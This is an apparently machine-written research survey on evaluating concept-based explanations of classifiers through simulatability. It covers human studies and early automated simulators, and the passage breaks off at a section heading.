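# Evaluating concept-based explanations with automated simulatability, and whether LLM simulators can replace human studies

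## Concept-based explanations and what simulatability measures

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to give people usable accounts of why a model produces its outputs. One kind of account, the concept-based explanation, describes a model's behaviour through human-readable concepts that some method finds in the model's internal computations. To test an explanation's simulatability, someone reads it and then tries to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The simulatability score is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs.

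Running this test with people is slow and costly, so researchers have begun to replace the human participants with large language models (LLMs). The fullest attempt for concept-based explanations is the framework presented in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Whether LLMs can replace people here depends on what the test measures.

### A model that reads biographies

The explained model is the model whose outputs an explanation is about. One example is a classifier that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. A classifier is a function f that gives each input x one label from a fixed list. In ConSim's version of this task, the list has ten professions, including surgeon, physician, nurse, dentist, professor and attorney. The dataset also contains the correct answer for each biography, called the gold label, and the model sometimes gets it wrong. The simulator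 is the person or model that tries to predict the explained model's outputs, and an LLM in that role is called an LLM simulator.

To get from the text to the answer, the model computes internal activations, a long list of numbers that represents the biography at some layer of the network. We can write this as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the text into activations and g turns the activations into a profession. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a clear concept, such as whether the text mentions teeth. Most methods instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers, and treat each direction as a concept.

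Concept extraction finds the directions from a table A, which holds the activations of many biographies, one per row. It looks for a small table W of directions and a table U of how strongly each concept is present in each biography, such that A ≈ UW. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed for image classifiers that the existing methods all solve this problem and differ in the constraints they put on the tables.

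Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation, then picks perpendicular directions along which the biographies vary most. It can miss a concept that every example shares, because that concept does not vary. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does much the same without subtracting the average. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, so knowing how much of one concept a biography contains doesn't help you predict the others. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in any of the three tables. Each biography is then a sum of parts with nothing subtracted, but the method only works on a model whose activations are never negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reproduce the activations through a middle layer, with a penalty that pushes most of that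 layer's units to zero. Each unit is a concept, and each biography activates only a few.

A direction is a list of numbers that people can't read, so concept interpretation gives it a description. The simpler of the two methods in ConSim lists the five words that activate the direction most strongly. In one example with 20 NMF concepts, Poché and colleagues got a direction with the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". Another had "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". A third included "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent", and it is hard to say what concept these words represent.

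Concept importance is a number for how much each concept contributes to one prediction (local importance) or to a whole class (global importance). In the same example, the two concepts that count towards the class "dentist" are one about teeth and one made up of Indian names and places. The first is obvious, but the second suggests that the model leans towards "dentist" when a biography mentions Delhi. Someone who knows this might foresee a mistake that common sense would not predict.

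Besides concepts, this literature uses two other kinds of explanation, word attributions and rationales. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tests all three. A word attribution scores each word in an input by its contribution to the output, so it might highlight "dental" in a biography. A rationale is a free-text justification, usually written by an LLM, such as "the text mentions dental procedures". Attributions show where the model found its evidence in an input, while concepts are meant to describe that evidence and can describe a whole class as well as a single case. However, concepts have to be interpreted, and a good direction can be given a bad description at that step. Rationales are the easiest to read, but there is no guarantee that they describe what the model computed.

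### From a definition to a test

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their explanations were sets of example images, and participants had to assign a new image to the right group. Kim et al. measured both speed and accuracy, whereas the studies that led to ConSim measure accuracy.

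Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea of simulatability into two general tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

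Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the form of both tasks. Asking people to invent edits is hard to do at scale, so Hase and Bansal supplied the edited input themselves and asked what the model would now output. Hong and Roth (2026) use this version in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, and the rest of this report calls it counterfactual simulation. With the biographies, a forward question would be "Which profession will the model name for this new biography?" A counterfactual question would be "The model said 'dentist' for this text, and here is the explanation. What does the model say now that 'Delhi' has been changed to 'Denver'?"

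The change to forward simulation fixed a flaw in the original task, where many explanations give away the answer. LIME, a popular attribution method, reports the model's predicted probability along with its word scores, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation of the test item can read off the output. Concept explanations have the same problem. If a test biography came with a note that the teeth concept had contributed strongly, anyone would answer "dentist" without reading the biography or learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test items, and ConSim does too. Its simulator may receive a global explanation at the start and local explanations with the learning examples, which are inputs shown together with the explained model's outputs, but the test biographies come without explanations of their own.

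In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay visible because it concerns the original input, while the question concerns the edited one. A simulator could still ignore the explanation and repeat the model's old answer every time. Hase and Bansal countered this strategy by choosing edits so that the output had a 50% chance of staying the same.

### Faithful, simple, and possibly useless

Most measures of concept-based explanations don't involve a reader. Some measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. A typical faithfulness metric for concepts reconstructs the model's activations from the concepts, runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction, and measures how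 much the outputs change. Other measures assess complexity, for instance by counting the concepts or the average number active per input.

These metrics are easy to compute, and they catch some defects. For example, an extraction method that discards half of the information the model uses will reconstruct its outputs badly. But faithfulness metrics are proxies, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and their results can vary across tasks and models, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that without human evaluation, it is hard to make any claim about either faithfulness or intelligibility.

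Concept-based explanations can also have wrong labels, which reconstruction error and the number of concepts don't detect because both depend only on the directions. Suppose someone shuffled the word lists, so that the direction for teeth was labelled "attorney, lawyer, counsel". Neither measure would change, but a reader would be thoroughly misled. The simulatability score should fall, because it also depends on the words and how the reader interprets them.

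An explanation can be faithful but useless. An extreme example is a printout of all the model's weights, which is complete but helps no one. SVD is a more realistic example. In ConSim, it does better than other methods on several of the standard metrics, but its concepts are less useful for predicting the model. The replication by Poché and colleagues (2026) illustrates this with a biography model choosing between dentist, physician and surgeon. The leading SVD concept for "dentist" is "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counts against the class, while the SAE concept is "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counts in favour. The SVD direction may well accurately describe an axis the model uses, but knowing that academic language counts against "dentist" is little help in telling a dentist from a surgeon.

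An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect the model's reasons, yet users would do better with them because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs. In a two-class simulation test, a participant who saw these highlights on the test items could score almost perfectly by choosing the wrong label whenever punctuation was highlighted and the right label otherwise.

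Withholding explanations at test time closes that route, but a reader can still predict the model well from a false explanation. For example, the reader might be told that the biography model detects dentists by mentions of teeth, when it actually uses the letters "D.D.S." after the name. If most biographies with one feature also have the other, a reader who believes the explanation will predict the model well except on biographies that have only one.

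Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) holds nearly the opposite, that forward and counterfactual simulation can serve as rigorous tests of faithfulness. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Jacovi and Goldberg's warning concerns how well users do at their own task with a model's help. They also list forward simulation among the ways researchers have checked whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. Matching decisions is some evidence of faithfulness, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that give the same predictions on ordinary inputs. A counterfactual test can, with the right edits. For example, if "D.D.S." is deleted and the mentions of teeth are kept, the false explanation gives the wrong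 prediction. The forward test in ConSim makes no such edits, so its score is best read as a measure of how useful an explanation is for prediction, and faithfulness has to be tested in other ways.

### Why only the gain counts

Suppose the test has 20 biographies. A simulator first sees the learning examples without an explanation and correctly predicts the explained model's output on 13 of the 20, so the no-explanation baseline is 13/20 = 0.65. The same simulator then gets the same material with the explanation added and predicts 15 correctly, a score of 0.75. The gain is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10.

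We can learn almost nothing about the explanation from the 0.75 alone, because the simulator can predict some of the model's answers without it. If a biography mentions root canals, for example, the model will probably answer "dentist". The learning examples give the simulator more information about how the model behaves. The 0.65 baseline already reflects all of this. Another explanation might also reach 0.75 on an easier set of biographies where the baseline was 0.75 as well, and it would have contributed nothing. The difference between the two scores measures the explanation's contribution only if the simulator, the test items and the learning examples are the same in both conditions.

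The choice of test items also matters. If the explained model were right 95% of the time, a simulator could score 0.95 by giving the gold label everywhere, and an explanation could barely improve the score. A simulator takes this task-solving shortcut when it predicts the correct answer to the task instead of the model's answer. Hase and Bansal countered it by balancing items the model got right with items it got wrong, and ConSim also selects half its items from the model's errors. If the model gets 10 of the 20 biographies wrong, giving the gold label everywhere scores exactly 0.50. At least three of the 13 correct predictions in the baseline must then be for biographies the model got wrong.

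A gain of 0.10 here is a difference of two biographies. If two predictions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, a result that one-sided is about as likely by chance as two coin tosses landing on the same side, which happens half the time. Any serious comparison needs many such tests. Even a solid gain doesn't show how the explanation helped, since it may have given away an answer that the test was supposed to hide (label leakage). A gain of zero is even harder to interpret, because the explanation may be empty, the word lists may be unintelligible, or the simulator may not have used them.

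### Reliability and validity

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered evaluation without humans most appropriate for measures that human experiments had already validated. An LLM simulator does a task designed for people without any people taking part, so by this standard, human experiments have to validate it first.

A measure should be checked for reliability, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated, and for validity, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture. For example, if a reliable measure ranks NMF above PCA with one sample of biographies, it should do so with another sample, and preferably with a reworded prompt or a different LLM. Tests of this general kind come from measurement theory, which *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used to evaluate the metrics for concept-based explanations.

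A simulator's scores can be perfectly repeatable without carrying any information about the explanations. For example, an LLM that ignores every explanation and always answers with the gold label scores 0.50 on a balanced test every time, whether the explanations are good or nonsense.

An LLM could also fail less obviously, by using the explanations in ways people cannot. It might use twenty word lists at once, where a person would give up after five. Its ranking of methods could then reflect real differences in how much the explanations help an LLM, and still be wrong for human readers. Agreement among several LLMs would not rule this out, because they may share the same abilities and weaknesses. Only a comparison with people on the same explanations can show whether the ranking holds for them, and ConSim did not include one. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof"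 that human simulators would produce a similar ranking.

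## Human studies of simulatability and why they are hard to scale

Two experiments set the pattern for testing simulatability with people. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students in person on text and tabular data, and Colin, Fel and colleagues later tested several hundred online workers on images. Neither tested concept-based explanations, but other researchers have since used the design of the image experiment to do so.

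### Thirty-two students and five methods

Hase and Bansal recruited undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve probabilities, and paid them $15 an hour. The explanations covered two models. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

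Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME is the attribution method mentioned earlier. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Prototype shows the known case that the model treats as most similar to the input. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips. Composite combines all four.

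In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, put them away, and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. Ten students returned to do another dataset and method. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests with 2,166 predictions.

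Without explanations, the students predicted 63% of the outputs on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. On reviews, every method changed accuracy by less than 4 points, with margins of 9 to 13 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the only clear gain was for the Prototype method on counterfactual questions (9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6). In the forward test, the kind ConSim uses, three of the five methods slightly lowered accuracy.

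Even the two successes could be due to chance. The two groupings contain twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty will look like a success even if no explanation helps anyone. A standard correction for twenty comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0025, and these two were 0.014 and 0.032. The null results are also weak evidence that the other methods don't help, because with a margin of 10 points the study would probably miss a useful gain of 5 points.

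One item shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule for this output was the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor's rule only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave the students no information about the edited sentence. The model's output changed to negative, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students saw explanations.

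The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to answer correctly when they rated an explanation higher. A cheap survey of which explanations people like is therefore a poor replacement for a simulatability test.

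### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticised this design because every student saw the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could raise the second score and make explanations look better than they are. This can't easily account for the gains near zero, but it casts more doubt on the two successes.

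Colin and colleagues therefore assigned different people to each condition. They gathered data from 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Participants had to pass a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, and catch trials in which the answer was still on the screen. The analysis used the 723 who passed.

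They worked on three tasks, each with its own image classifier:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this.
- **Leaves.** The model distinguished two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when.

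Each task had eight conditions with about 30 people in each. Six conditions used attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to the model. A baseline group got no explanations. A control group got heatmaps of whatever stands out visually in the image, which contain no information about the model. This control tests whether people do better simply because an extra picture makes them pay more attention.

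Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's outputs and the heatmaps, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at that round's five examples during the test. Hase and Bansal had not allowed this, and some of their students said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

Colin and colleagues report utility, the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without them. On huskies and wolves, the baseline group predicted about 62% of the outputs correctly and the group with Grad-CAM heatmaps about 82%, for a utility of 1.34. Two other methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, were also significantly better than the baseline. On leaves, the best methods reached 1.13. On foxes, no method beat the baseline. The control heatmaps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so uninformative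 explanations gave no real help and may have done harm.

The methods ranked differently from task to task. Plain saliency maps tied for last place on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. A ranking from one dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, which is the main reason to want a large grid of experiments. Faithfulness metrics could not replace these experiments, because they were at most weakly related to utility, and the relation may have been negative.

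Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model relied on, but not which features of those parts it used. If the heatmaps for both species highlight the ears, a participant still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Concepts are supposed to supply this information.

### What people have done with concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a method that uses NMF to extract concepts from an image classifier and shows each concept as a set of image crops. Under Colin's protocol, CRAFT had a utility of 1.53 on huskies and wolves, where participants correctly predicted about 94% of the model's outputs. On leaves it scored 1.15, barely above the best heatmaps. On foxes it scored 0.87, meaning people did worse with the concepts than with no explanation.

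CRAFT applied simulatability to concept-based explanations before ConSim did. Poché and colleagues wrote in ConSim that, to their knowledge, no previous work had done this, although the two papers share an author, Agustin Picard. Their claim could at most be true for text.

The human evaluations that Poché and colleagues cite measured how people judge the concepts themselves, not whether the concepts help anyone predict a model. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used human experiments to compare how meaningful people found the concepts from different extraction methods, and NMF did best. In *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), participants compared lists of concepts that GPT-4, people and an older algorithm had produced for sets of images.

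In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can use. The study involved 125 Mechanical Turk workers and a model that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms. Participants saw an image and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. The software then added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four classes, and the class with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the model's output.

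People recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given a list of 8, and 57% when given 32. Their median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Their predictions matched the model's about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. A separate group, which saw example images for each class but no concepts, scored 60% in under 12 seconds per image. With roughly 30 people per group and large differences between individuals, a gap of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

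Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the correct list of concepts leads to the model's output. A participant who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so participants fell short of that only because they misread the images. An LLM that made fewer of these mistakes would score higher, which would make the same explanations seem far more useful than people found them.

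Since ConSim, the closest human study on text has been *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the ECO-Concept method. Its 24 participants predicted the outputs of classifiers for beer reviews and news articles. Without explanations, they were right 81% of the time on beer reviews and 71% on news articles. With ECO-Concept, they reached 98% and 87%, and with COCKATIEL, an NMF-based method, they reached 97% and 83%.

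These gains are large, but the explanations stayed on the screen during the test and showed how much each concept contributed to each class. A participant could add up the contributions to get the answer, which is label leakage. The comparison between methods also uses very little data. Three people answered each of the 20 questions per dataset, so each score is based on 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is one answer on beer and two on news.

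In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided the leak while using Colin's protocol to compare their own concept method with CRAFT and with ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts. They recruited 531 people and kept 465. VisionLogic scored 1.25 on huskies and wolves, and again no method beat the baseline on foxes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (late 2026) also measured how often participants' answers matched a model's output, with explanations based on bird parts.

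Other recent studies involve people but don't ask them to predict a model's outputs. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for the image that didn't belong among those representing a concept, and tried to name the concept. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators used the description of a sparse autoencoder unit to choose which of two texts activates it. They got about 44 of 50 right with the new method's descriptions and 31 or 32 with those from two older methods. Guessing would give 25. This is a good test of concept interpretation, but a person could pass it without knowing how the concept affects the model's output.

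The human simulatability studies of concepts that withheld explanations at test time used images. Sun and colleagues used text but left the explanations visible. None of these studies covers the text classifiers and extraction methods that ConSim compares.

### The size of a modest grid

Suppose we wanted to compare 6 concept extraction methods on 4 datasets and 3 explained models. That makes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cells. With 30 people per cell, as in Colin's experiment, we would need 2,160 participants. Each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model also needs a baseline group without explanations and a control group with meaningless explanations, which adds 720 people, for a total of 2,880. If the same proportion failed the screening as in Colin's experiment, we would have to recruit about 4,600.

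This grid of 72 cells has only one way of describing the concepts and one number of concepts per model. Including both of ConSim's ways of describing them would double the number of cells. For comparison, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports a series of experiments that needed 3,800 participants to vary just two properties of a model.

Paying participants is less of a problem than one might expect. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one task at about $50, which would come to $4,800 for the 96 groups in our grid. Our participants would take longer than theirs, because they would have to read biographies, study lists of concepts and choose among ten professions. Theirs chose between two classes of images and finished within eight minutes. At half an hour each and $12 an hour, our 2,880 participants would cost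 about $17,000, before fees and payments to people who fail the screening.

Poché and colleagues call human studies on this scale "prohibitively costly", which seems too strong for a single grid, since a well-funded lab could pay for one. The phrase better fits everyday research, where someone changes a setting in a sparse autoencoder and wants to know the same day whether the explanations improved.

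Colin's design saves some work because a new method needs new participants only for its own condition. Fel and colleagues, for example, compared CRAFT with the baseline and heatmap results that Colin's team had already collected. But this works only if the images, models and instructions stay the same. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets, so they had to run every condition again.

### Small gains

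Thirty people per cell is also a small sample. On Colin's leaf task, the smallest gain that reached statistical significance was about 8 percentage points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so detecting a gain half that size takes about four times as many people. Our grid would then need more than 11,000 participants. A ranking depends on the differences between good explanation methods, which are likely to be smaller than the difference between a good explanation and none. We repeat this calculation with measured effects in a later section.

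Testing each person both with and without explanations would require fewer people, because differences in ability between people would not affect the comparison. But it brings back the practice effect that Colin and colleagues objected to, so researchers could mistake improvement from practice for understanding gained from the explanations.

A good explanation will also look useless if participants forget the examples before the test. Colin and colleagues kept the examples on the screen, and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated between training and test items. Both solutions are sensible, but they change the task, so scores from different designs aren't comparable.

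### Sensitivity to presentation

People also misread explanations for reasons unrelated to the explained model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues found that when people read word attributions, their ratings of a word's importance depended on the lengths of the word and the sentence and on how many explanations they had already seen, even though the display showed the importance directly.

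*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects on Wikipedia texts, whereas the earlier study used short restaurant reviews. Capitalisation and the position of a sentence in the sequence also mattered. The effects appeared even when the importance values were random.

Both studies are about attributions, but a concept explanation in the style of ConSim is also a set of words with importance attached. If one method produces longer or capitalised words, such as "D.D.S.", people may give its concepts more weight for that reason alone. Schuff and colleagues could correct for word length and repeated exposure, but researchers can't correct for distortions they don't know about.

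### Predicting a model and using it well

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants models that made identical predictions but differed in how many input features they used and whether participants could see how they worked. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following its advice when doing so would have helped them.

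*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to identify the more accurate of two models, and found no evidence that the number of features made a difference. So the properties that make a model easy to simulate don't necessarily help with other tasks. This limits what we can conclude from any simulatability score, whether it comes from a person or an LLM.

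### What a substitute would have to keep

Human studies have several strengths that LLM simulators would need to match. One is that participants have the same limits as the people the explanations are meant for. For example, participants had trouble with lists of 32 concepts.

People's scores also don't rise when explanations contain nothing useful, as with the control heatmaps in Colin's experiment. A simulator's scores shouldn't rise in that case either, because otherwise its gains could come from any extra text in the prompt. Real explanations should also sometimes fail to improve its scores, as happened for people with the foxes.

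Finally, people differ in how well they can use an explanation. In Ramaswamy's experiment, individual accuracy with 8 concepts had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so an explanation that worked well for one person could be nearly useless to another. Running one LLM thirty times does not capture this variation, because all the answers come from essentially the same reader. Celar and Byrne's study of explanations, which was repeated with seven language models, and a 28-person study from 2026 both allow a direct comparison between people and LLMs.

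Human results are an imperfect standard for such a comparison. The participants are mostly online workers or students, and engineers who would use these explanations at work might read them differently. In the CRAFT, ECO-Concept and VisionLogic studies, the researchers compared their own method with others, and theirs scored highest on most tasks. Geng and colleagues also point out that the usual statistical tests assume roughly bell-shaped data, that accuracies close to 100% don't fit this assumption, and that earlier studies had not checked it.

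The most serious problem is replication. These are the utility scores from the CRAFT and VisionLogic experiments on the two tasks they have in common, where 1.00 is the baseline without explanations:

| Explanation | Huskies, CRAFT experiment | Huskies, VisionLogic experiment | Foxes, CRAFT experiment | Foxes, VisionLogic experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
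| ACE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | not tested | 1.25 | not tested | 0.98 |

On the husky and wolf images, participants who saw CRAFT explanations predicted about 94% of the model's outputs in the earlier experiment, the best result for any explanation tested until then. In the later experiment, CRAFT participants predicted about 61%, which was worse than with no explanation. Geng and colleagues had adapted the data and rerun all the methods in their own setup, so this was not an exact replication. For instance, the fox images must have been much easier to predict, because the baseline group scored about 86%, compared with about 60% for Colin's baseline group.

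CRAFT may help only with certain images, or the way Geng and colleagues displayed its concepts may have made them harder to use. The published scores are not enough to tell which. If CRAFT helped an LLM simulator on huskies and wolves, that result would agree with one of these human studies and contradict the other.

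## The first automated simulators, 2020 to 2023

The first researchers to automate the test trained a separate model to take the human participant's place. By 2023, others were giving the explanations to GPT-4 in a prompt instead. This required much less training but also changed what the score measures.

### Students and teachers

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the explained model the teacher and the simulator the student. They compare the student to someone applying to graduate school who studies past applications and the committee's decisions. If the committee also gave useful reasons, the applicant should get better at predicting its decisions on new applications.

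The student learns once from inputs and the teacher's outputs, and once from the same data plus explanations. In both cases, it then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs without seeing explanations. The value of the explanations is again the gain over the no-explanation baseline.

The teacher was a film review classifier with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that an attribution method scored highest. Because the students were also neural networks, Pruthi and colleagues couldn't just explain the highlights to them, so they built the highlights into the training in two ways. Attention regularisation penalises the student when its word weights differ from the highlights. Multitask learning trains the student to predict the highlights as well as the teacher's output.

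One student, based on the language model BERT, learned from 2,000 reviews with attention regularisation. It matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews both without explanations and with LIME. Highlights from the teacher's attention weights raised this to 95.2%, a small but statistically significant gain.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried a coded explanation, which marked the first words of the review if the output was positive and the next few if it was negative. Anyone who saw the marked words at test time could tell the output from their position. When the same student was tested without explanations, the code lowered its score to 88.3%.

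This safeguard worked less well for an older type of network, the LSTM. With multitask learning on 4,000 reviews, its score rose from 71.1% to 77.4% with the coded highlights and to 75.8% with random ones. Highlights from DeepLIFT, a real attribution method, raised it only to 74.8%. Some of this student's apparent benefit must have come from learning an extra task, whatever the highlights contained. The effect had mostly disappeared at 8,000 reviews.

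The rankings of methods were fairly reliable. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. τ averaged 0.95 when they changed the settings of one kind of student, and 0.52 across different students and ways of learning. A τ of 0.52 means two rankings put about three-quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order.

Their evidence on validity is much weaker. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's outputs on 20 others, half of which the teacher had got wrong. They scored 68% after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after attention explanations and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with ten people per group the study could have missed a sizeable effect. It also had no group without explanations. The experiment doesn't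 support the students' ranking, but it is too small to refute it.

Later researchers built on the method anyway. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) used the students' success as a training signal to improve the explanations. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained simulators to compare highlighted words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, by up to 7.9 points. Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiment.

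Two of the 2024 paper's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies. The paper cites Pruthi's work for this, but the crowdworker experiment does not show it. The second is that the highlights can stay visible at test time because they add no information to the input. The coded highlights show that the choice of which words to highlight can itself give away the output. The 7.9 points may therefore include label leakage. The score does not correct for this, unlike leakage-adjusted simulatability, which separates explanations that reveal the answer from those that don't.

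### Training on what participants would see

Pruthi's student models learned from highlights in ways that people could not. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to stay closer to a user study. In their method, SimEvals, a researcher trains a separate model, called an agent, for each candidate explanation. The agent gets the same information as a study participant and learns to answer the same questions. Its accuracy on new questions shows how much the explanation helps, so the researcher can test only the promising explanations on people.

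Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- **Forward simulation.** The agent predicted the outputs of an income classifier, as in Hase and Bansal's study.
- **Counterfactual reasoning.** The agent had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased.
- **Data bugs.** The agent had to detect whether a model's training data contained a particular error. In the faulty data, the age of some high earners had been replaced with the average age.

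For forward simulation, they compared the agents with Hase and Bansal's students. For each of the other tasks, they recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition. The explanations included SHAP, an attribution method that divides the output among the features, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the agents' accuracy in the largest setting for each task.

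| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

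In the two new studies, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most. When an agent did far better with one explanation than another, people did too, but smaller differences did not carry over to people. In counterfactual reasoning, the agents scored higher with SHAP than with GAM, and higher with GAM than with no explanation, while people's average scores were in the reverse order. Those human differences were not significant, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on small gaps between agents.

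The forward simulation result is less convincing than it looks because the agents received an explanation with every test item, whereas Hase and Bansal had withheld explanations from their students during the test. An agent given LIME's word or feature scores can learn to add them up and recover the output, which would explain the 100%. The students had to remember what they had learned about the model. Both groups did best with LIME, but on different tasks, and the students' gain from LIME could be due to chance.

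The following year, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an existing study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts had judged online transactions using a model's fraud score and one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, and none improved the SimEvals agents' decisions either.

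Two null results are weak evidence of agreement, especially with only 500 test transactions per condition. Martin and colleagues also checked individual transactions, which is a harder test. The agents' outputs predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's own score did, so using the agents gave no better predictions. The task was also to detect fraud, which people can do well without being able to predict the model's output.

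SimEvals is most useful for ruling explanations out. If a capable agent can't extract useful information from an explanation after a thousand examples, people probably can't either. A high score shows only that the explanation contains useful information. Chen and colleagues never proposed replacing people with the agents, and the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) agrees that doing so is not yet realistic, because cognitive biases and other factors also affect human decisions.

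### What the simulator already knows

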